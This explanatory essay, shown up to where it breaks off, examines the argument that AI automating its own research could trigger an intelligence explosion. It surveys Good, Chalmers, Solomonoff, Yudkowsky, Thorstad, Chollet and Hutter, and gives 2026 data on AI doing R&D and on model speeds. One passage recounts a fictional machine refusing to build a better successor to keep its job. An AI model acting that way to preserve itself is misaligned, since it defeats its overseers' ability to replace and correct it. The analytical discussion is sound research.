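# Intelligence explosion through faster and larger AI systems: the argument and the evidence, field by field

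## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1950s. It has recently become a practical question too, because AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors. One route to an explosion is ordinary improvement, in which AI systems become faster, cheaper, more numerous and more capable, overtake people in one field after another, and speed up their own development once AI research is among those fields.

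### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

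Good also addressed two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there is no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could then be built for twice the money. He offered no evidence for this guess about how far apart ordinary and extraordinary ability are. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

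He had made the argument before, near the end of a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), starts from a weaker premise. The machine only has to be "good enough" for people to set it to work designing an even better one, and at that point the explosion begins. Good imagined that such a machine would cost $100 million. It would not have to beat people at everything, so this premise suits present AI better, since today's systems are very uneven in ability.

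In the lecture, Good also guessed that the change would be sudden. He supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size, and so expected "only a very short transition period" before excellent machines became plentiful. This guess has held up poorly, since AI systems far less capable than a human researcher have been useful for years. He did add that work on general-purpose computers would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt, which is closer to what happened. His dates were wrong too. In 1959 he predicted a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. These errors are reasons to doubt Good's forecasts, but they don't weaken his inference, which is about what happens after someone builds an ultraintelligent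 machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises in 2010. Others developed a related argument for a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever-shorter cycles.

### Two steps that need different evidence

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a prediction that combines two claims. The first is that AI systems grow in speed, capacity and capability until they surpass people in a given field. The second is that when the field is AI research, the gain is used to improve AI further, and progress accelerates.

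Chess programs have been better than any human player for decades, but their strength at chess has not sped up AI research, because designing a chess program is a different task from playing chess. Some programs train by playing against themselves, so a stronger player supplies stronger practice games. Even then, the training method their programmers wrote stays the same, and the training improves only their chess.

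So evidence that AI has overtaken people at chess, or at anything else, supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second. The second depends on how research progress responds to more and better researchers. Suppose that every improvement makes AI systems twice as productive at research, that AI does all the research, and that the first improvement takes a year. If each further improvement needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven and the fourth about five, and progress speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as improvements demand more and more work. Economists express the balance between rising productivity and rising difficulty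 as a single number, the returns to research effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence but reject the word "unquestionably". In their models, even full automation (AI doing every task of AI research without people) need not produce an explosion. Ideas may become harder to find too quickly, or research may run short of inputs that software can't supply, such as computing hardware or data.

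They also define "intelligence explosion" much more strictly than Chan and colleagues do, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The looser definition is more useful, because literal infinity is a property of equations, and a burst that sped up progress tenfold for two years and then died away would matter enormously without meeting the strict definition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives another reason to keep the two definitions separate, which is that some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. He argues that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation time (the time one trip around the feedback loop takes) shrinks rapidly towards zero.

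The loop can run through hardware, software or both. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better software alone, with the stock of hardware fixed.

### Speed, capacity, capability and efficiency

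"Better AI" can mean several things, and each affects the argument differently. For example, a researcher might need five working days to turn an idea into a tested program.

*Speed* is how much sequential work one AI system does in a given time. A researcher working ten times faster would finish a five-day task in half a day, with the same ideas and the same mistakes.

*Capacity* is how much work all the running copies of an AI system do in a given time. A thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working at the ordinary pace, do a thousand weeks of work in one week if the work splits into pieces that don't have to wait for each other. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a thousand copies finish no sooner than one. The copies may also all try the same thing. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that agents running on similar models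 draw on the same range of solutions, so each added agent contributes less.

*Capability* is which tasks an AI system can do, and how well. A more capable researcher can have an idea that a less capable one wouldn't reach in a lifetime. Capability is sometimes hard to distinguish from capacity, because when answers are easy to check, a thousand mediocre attempts can produce a result that seems to require more talent. Many attempts help less when checking is slow or a matter of judgement, since it is hard to pick out the good ones.

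*Efficiency* is how much work of a given quality an AI system does per unit of computing. If the computers that used to run one AI researcher can now run two equally good ones, efficiency has doubled, and the owner can either run a second copy or spend less on computing. By raising efficiency, software progress can enlarge an AI workforce without new chips.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective one consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality one can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't. Good had already distinguished the first two. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel",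 because so much of the brain works simultaneously.

Forecasters often combine several of these quantities into one threshold. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects examples, including one from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, which is met when AI can supply, for each researcher at an AI company, 30 equally able substitutes that each think 30 times as fast. Together, the substitutes have 900 times the researcher's capacity but the same capability. Nine hundred substitutes working at human speed would have the same capacity but would be less useful, because they couldn't speed up tasks whose steps must be done in order.

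The human range in a field is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person. An AI system above that range is superhuman in the field, whatever it can do elsewhere. "Superintelligence" usually refers to a higher level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. An AI system might therefore be a better researcher than anyone alive without being superintelligent, because a good laboratory could still achieve more.

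### Compute, tokens and benchmarks

Compute means computing hardware and its use. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on many examples. Inference compute runs the finished model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often through trial training runs that never become a product. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a company that runs a vast number of AI systems as researchers has less hardware left for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They found no data on what share of research spending goes to running AI systems as researchers. That use is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six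 months.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Speed is therefore often measured in tokens per second, and prices are quoted per million tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix is scored on whether it passes the project's own tests. Once models score close to 100%, researchers call the benchmark saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The time horizon partly avoids this problem by measuring the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, though the system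 itself may finish much sooner.

### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the discussion uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but people often mean different things by it. Whitfill and Cunningham listed several uses in a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham also quotes Clark distinguishing two versions, a "maximalist" one, which is the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, which is a compounding speedup in the laboratories'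 productivity.

The term also has an older meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the subject in 2008, he meant a single running AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this the "hard" kind, in which the new version keeps the old one's memories and goals. In the "easy" kind, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. The mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe needs only the easy kind. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes another test. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems.

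People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because its Claude models wrote it. That already counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest definition, but not under Favaro and Clark's, as they say themselves. Because of this ambiguity, Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. "Feedback loop" is the safer term for the process in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further.

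### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while in 2023 the best systems completed tasks that take experts a few seconds. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and in June Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue.

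Progress has also been uneven across fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speedup on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically. Some results in AI research can be checked this way, such as whether a training program runs faster, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth a year of work. That is a reason to examine each field separately before drawing conclusions about AI research from any of them.

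Cunningham and colleagues estimate, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback loop is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

The first claim is easier to check. Prices and speeds of models are on record, as are the dates when programs overtook people in particular fields, and researchers can give an AI system and a person the same task under controlled conditions. A few companies hold the most direct evidence about the second claim. They choose what to publish and often measure output by such things as lines of code, a figure that Anthropic itself says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Researchers can use conceptual arguments and growth models to work out what would have to be true for progress to accelerate. To judge whether it is true, they have to rely on statistical estimates from past research,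 made when people did nearly all of it, and on the judgement of experts, who disagree.

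## Conceptual arguments for and against an explosion

### Faster computers designing faster computers

The simplest argument for an explosion requires only that machines become faster, not cleverer. Suppose it takes two years of research to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are AI systems of human ability running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so within four years speed would pass any finite limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument this form in a 1996 essay, which he later marked "obsolete". *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) calls the process a speed explosion.

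The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, because the researchers double in speed each time. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, a little over 1.1 years and so on, for a total of eight years. So even this large increase in the research required only delays the explosion from year four to year eight. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is steady. If each needs more than twice as much, the doublings slow down.

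A delay that faster thinking can't shorten keeps speed from ever becoming infinite. If every new chip spends three months in a factory, however fast its designers are, the doubling times in the frictionless series become 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 years and so on, approaching three months. This fits Ord's result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that speed becomes infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. But a doubling every three months still produces as much progress in each calendar year as the old pace did in eight.

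The idea goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although his version depends on the number of researchers and not on how fast each one thinks. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, relative to its starting value, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Two equations connect them:

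dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the spending buys machines. In the second, computing per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would double computing per dollar every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. That date is about 21 years away if the yearly budget buys a hundredth of the human community at starting prices, about 11 if it buys a tenth, and about four and a half if it buys the equivalent of the whole community. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore shortens the time by less than a factor of five.

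Solomonoff didn't believe the infinity his equations predicted, since infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had required a series of new technologies (vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits), and he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He also left out any increase in the difficulty of research, and assumed that ten times as many researchers would make ten times as much progress. In an afterthought he called that last assumption too pessimistic, for a reason discussed below.

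### From faster to cleverer

In a pure speed explosion, the researchers become faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers pointed out that speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, though they combine well. If every two years of machine work produced a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would grow without bound within four years.

Chalmers laid out Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The extension premise is that such AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person. The amplification premise is that this will lead to superintelligence, which he placed as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three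 premises assume that nothing, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on, prevents capable systems from using their abilities.

In 2010 much of the dispute was about the equivalence premise, that people will build human-level AI. Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to as well, but he would still have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. The extension premise, that human-level AI will lead to AI smarter than humans, depends on how people build human-level AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get geniuses, and copying a brain more faithfully stops helping beyond a certain point. Machine learning can be extended, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since companies build today's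 systems with machine learning, the extension premise looks fairly safe.

The explosion would happen during amplification. If an AI system is more intelligent than its designers by some margin, and is a correspondingly better designer, it can build a successor that is ahead of it by at least the same margin, and the successor can do the same again. By mathematical induction, the sequence reaches any level of intelligence. The argument depends on the system being a "correspondingly better" designer. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes about 48 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about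 21%.

The induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so Chalmers has to add a separate premise that the later systems run on much faster hardware. The induction also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so he asks for a measure that agrees with intuition. This only partly helps, because people have few intuitions about how to compare two minds that are both far beyond their own.

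### One ability at a time

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs an ability G that amplifies itself, and another ability H that people care about and that depends on G. G could be programming skill, for example. For any system, G′ is the highest level of G that it can build into another system. G amplifies itself if people can build something better at G than they are, and if after that every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. If people can build a programmer 1.2 times as good as themselves, that programmer can build one at least 1.44 times as good as people, the next will be at least 1.73 times as good, and G explodes. H explodes too, provided that a large enough increase in G can always produce some further increase in H.

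In the feedback loop, G is skill at AI research, and H is skill in any other field. Superhuman medicine, like superhuman chess, doesn't start an explosion by itself. But skill at AI research can lead to skill in other fields even if the two are only loosely linked. An AI that does AI research doesn't have to know any medicine if it can build a system that does. Chalmers gives the example of happiness, where a better designer probably isn't happier but might be better at creating happy systems.

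The objection that proportionality can't hold to infinity doesn't apply to this version either, because proportionality only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach the level in question. The harder problem is that AI research may not be a single ability. It includes writing code, choosing what to try and judging what the results mean. If each generation of AI systems made the next better at programming but no better at choosing research questions, programming ability would amplify itself, but the ability to do AI research might not.

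Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. First, there may be no ability that amplifies itself far enough. In this group, he takes diminishing returns most seriously. Second, abilities that do amplify themselves far enough may come with little improvement in anything people care about. Third, people or machines may have such an ability but not use it. He thinks this is the most likely way for an explosion to fail.

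In 2012 David Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper *The Singularity* in a second paper of the same name. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on proportionality, the premise that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would produce still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit how good they can become. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same form, so its defenders need a reason to think that designing AI is unlike teaching.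 One possible reason is that an AI designer can redesign the system that learns, which a teacher can't do with a pupil's brain.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

Chalmers supported proportionality with a single comparison. He suggested that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing worked when the field was new and the easy discoveries were still available, so we can't infer later returns from his case. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Restating the claim in terms of design ability instead of intelligence doesn't help, since it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

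Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry added more people and money. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

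The semiconductor figure weakens the speed argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. The speed argument fails only when that increase reaches 100%. If chip research had been pure thought, and each doubling had made the thinkers twice as fast, a 14% increase would hardly have delayed the explosion. Chip research isn't pure thought, but the fishing comparison is not an objection until someone quantifies it.

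Thorstad is also arguing against growth that stays exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is far more than a burst that compresses years of progress into months. In one of Bostrom's models, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Over that much growth, the effects of even small obstacles to growth compound and become large. As a warning, Thorstad cites world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. He allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten a shorter process that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

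Bostrom defines the speed at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, he expects optimisation power to grow and recalcitrance to fall during the rise. Thorstad accepts several of the improvements Bostrom lists, such as training a system on a much larger library, but considers them quick early gains and sees no evidence that more would follow.

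Thorstad also argues from measurement that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance, citing chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. Here too, whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that grow exponentially. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has offered a better measure on which ability itself grows exponentially. But the feedback loop depends on how much faster the next improvement arrives, which chess ratings don't measure.

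*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats an intelligence explosion as a question of returns on investment, asking how much extra thought a system gets back when it uses the results of its thinking to improve its means of thinking. Yudkowsky's illustration is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it couldn't sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between generations of neutrons therefore determines whether anyone can react to the growth.

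Yudkowsky calls the sceptics' case the "intelligence fizzle". In many problems, performance grows only with the logarithm of the computing spent. A million units of work might then produce about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 would add roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one of him, and wouldn't be worth building. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes an intermediate position to the economist Robin Hanson, in which each unit of improvement leads to slightly more than one further unit (k just above 1), as in the world economy. AI would join that economy gradually, and the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

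Yudkowsky argues against a fizzle from the history of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each further gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve. He admits that this is a gross oversimplification, and it is weak evidence because natural selection searches for improvements very differently from a research laboratory. His better argument is that people could never use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas AI systems can use their gains to make themselves larger or faster. That is a reason not to predict AI's future directly from past growth, but it doesn't establish a value for k.

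### Minds and their surroundings

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet rejected an assumption shared by all the arguments so far, that intelligence is something a system has and can apply to any problem. In his own summary, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a whole culture, and its surroundings are currently the bottleneck. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising as civilisation and AI advance, but only at a linear pace.

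Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower for reshaping one's environment. Yudkowsky countered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison is fair, but Chollet could use it too, because people had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had much technology. Chalmers had already given critics who stressed embodiment and culture a more practical answer, which was that builders can give an AI system a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models also start out with a large part of human culture in the form of text.

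The surroundings can still limit the pace. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that speeds up while the world around it doesn't. From the agent's point of view, information arrives more and more slowly, which leaves more time to think about each piece. Its decisions should improve for a while, but there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of data. So Chollet's objection is strongest in fields where facts arrive slowly. A medical researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for patients to recover. In AI research, the surroundings are mostly computers and an experiment may take only hours, but experiments need chips, and faster thinking doesn't supply more of them.

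Thorstad generalizes from such bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This rules out a hypothesis of unlimited growth, but an explosion in the looser sense remains possible because a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

### Many minds, fast minds and better minds

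More computing power can make minds faster or more numerous, but Hutter doubts that either amounts to more intelligence. He imagines a society of AI minds living in a simulated world. If its computers speed everything up equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see the society accelerate until they can't follow it. Eventually it may look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Neither group would experience an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened.

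The puzzle matters less if we judge an explosion by how much AI progress happens per calendar year, which doesn't depend on how it feels from inside. Chalmers also doubted that the event would be so hard to notice, because insiders would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and the effects would reach outsiders.

If the society uses its extra computing to add minds instead, each mind stays as limited as before. Hutter accepts that a larger society may invent more per year, and that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and how intelligent the decision is. With fixed computing resources, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible "even with algorithmic improvements". He gives almost no argument for this claim, which amounts to denying that a software intelligence explosion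 can happen. Better algorithms get more intelligence from the same chips, and how much more is an empirical question.

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence follow the same divisions. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he says the three differ in direct reach, meaning what each can do straight away, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. The guide compares the speed and collective forms using an internet search. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. One fast mind can generally do the work of many slow ones by doing the parts in turn. The exception is a group whose members know different things, though even then a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

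Replacing an excellent mind with many mediocre ones is harder. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on a certain idea. Three thousand independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. But if the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, those attempts yield about three good answers and thirty bad ones that the checker can't tell apart. If the problem needs ten such ideas in succession, about ten thousand attempts are enough when researchers can check each idea before going on. If they can check only the finished result, each attempt has a one in 10³⁰ chance of success, and no realistic number of copies is enough. These calculations also assume independent attempts, but attempts by copies of one model aren't independent. And if an idea is completely out of a mind's reach, multiplying the attempts achieves nothing. Hutter observes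 that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, and a faster dog would still have only a dog's intelligence.

Chalmers and Solomonoff also give reasons to expect more from numbers and speed than this suggests. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. It is no cleverer than those geniuses, yet he would place it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Solomonoff argued in his afterthought that it is better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room. Human scientists can share only limited information through speech, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected scientific output to rise much more than in proportion to the machine's size.

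Whether he was right depends partly on why human science has become less productive per scientist. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reports counting significant advances from 1800 to 2000 and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude. He blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what the others produce. A physicist who had worked on graphene replies that the simple experiments had already been done, and that each of his own had been much harder than the last. These are informal remarks, and the counts rest on the reader's own lists. The cause matters for AI because machines that share memories might largely overcome poor communication, but they would face a shortage of easy experiments just as people do.

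In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) put much more weight on numbers. They think the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next jump to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and merge the results.

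Their evidence from AI is their own experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When working on a hard problem, the models produce something like a discussion among people with different views who question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy rose. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the pattern increased when training rewarded only correct answers. The finding supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion. It gives weaker support to the claim that intelligence needs a society, because a single model produced all the different views.

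Chollet agrees with Evans and colleagues that intelligence is collective. He concludes that a better brain can't set off an explosion, while they think explosions have happened several times, each time through a better collective. Good's argument works whether intelligence resides in individuals or in collectives, since a population of AI systems can improve the next population as well as one machine can improve its successor. But Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of these collectives, and if every round of improvement has to pass through people, it can't go faster than they do.

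### Upper limits

An explosion also requires room for intelligence to increase. Hutter first considers a world that contains only tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn and no amount of speed makes anyone more intelligent than a perfect player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but no practical computer could do it, so players can keep improving without reaching it. For the real world, Hutter uses a definition he developed with Shane Legg, which measures intelligence as an agent's average success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. On that measure every agent scores between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, but its score is an upper bound on intelligence as defined this way.

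Whether an upper bound on intelligence rules out an explosion again depends on the scale. If a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity over the same period. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a score of 1 doesn't seem infinitely better than 0.999, though he notes that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as in a sprint. How far people are below the bound matters more. Hutter doubts that they are already close to it but can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum.

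The case that there is room above human level is strongest for hardware. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's figures that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. A computer can also fill a building, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Hutter agrees that the ultimate limits on how much computing a piece of matter can do probably exclude a literal infinity. But today's computers are so far from those limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would, he thinks, come close enough to infinity.

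The limits of current chip technology could matter sooner. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them risks overheating the chip, and that a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Engineers may get around these limits by switching to another technology, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Thorstad replies that this takes time, and that growth slows in the meantime.

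## Measurements of how fast, how cheap and how numerous AI systems are

### How fast a model writes

Language models in ordinary service seem to think about two to seven times as fast as people, if a token from a model is worth a token of thinking. That is far less than the ten-million-fold speed advantage that electronic components may have over neurons. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect a model to write at least 35 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI, tests hardware by simulating many coding agents at once. In the results NVIDIA published, the hardware had to supply each agent with either 20 or 60 tokens a second. The estimate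 of two to seven times is based on these standards of service, and a company can run a model faster at a higher cost.

The chips' clock speed explains little of how fast a model writes. At 60 tokens a second, a chip that ticks two billion times a second ticks more than 30 million times per token. Much of that time is spent moving data. The system has to run through the whole model for each token, and it can't finish the next token until it has the current one. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with about a trillion weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the calculation assumes that all of them move from memory to the processors at every step. The rack's memory is rated at 576 terabytes a second, so each transfer would take nearly 0.9 milliseconds at that speed. When Epoch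 AI fitted the calculation to real test runs, the memory reached only about 30% of its rated speed, and other delays, such as communication between chips, added about 5 milliseconds per step. Those 5 milliseconds alone would keep the model below 200 steps a second, and a faster clock would do little to shorten them.

Software can make a bigger difference. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks the predictions in a single pass. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple the rate at which the same chips generate text.

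### Serving one user quickly or many users cheaply

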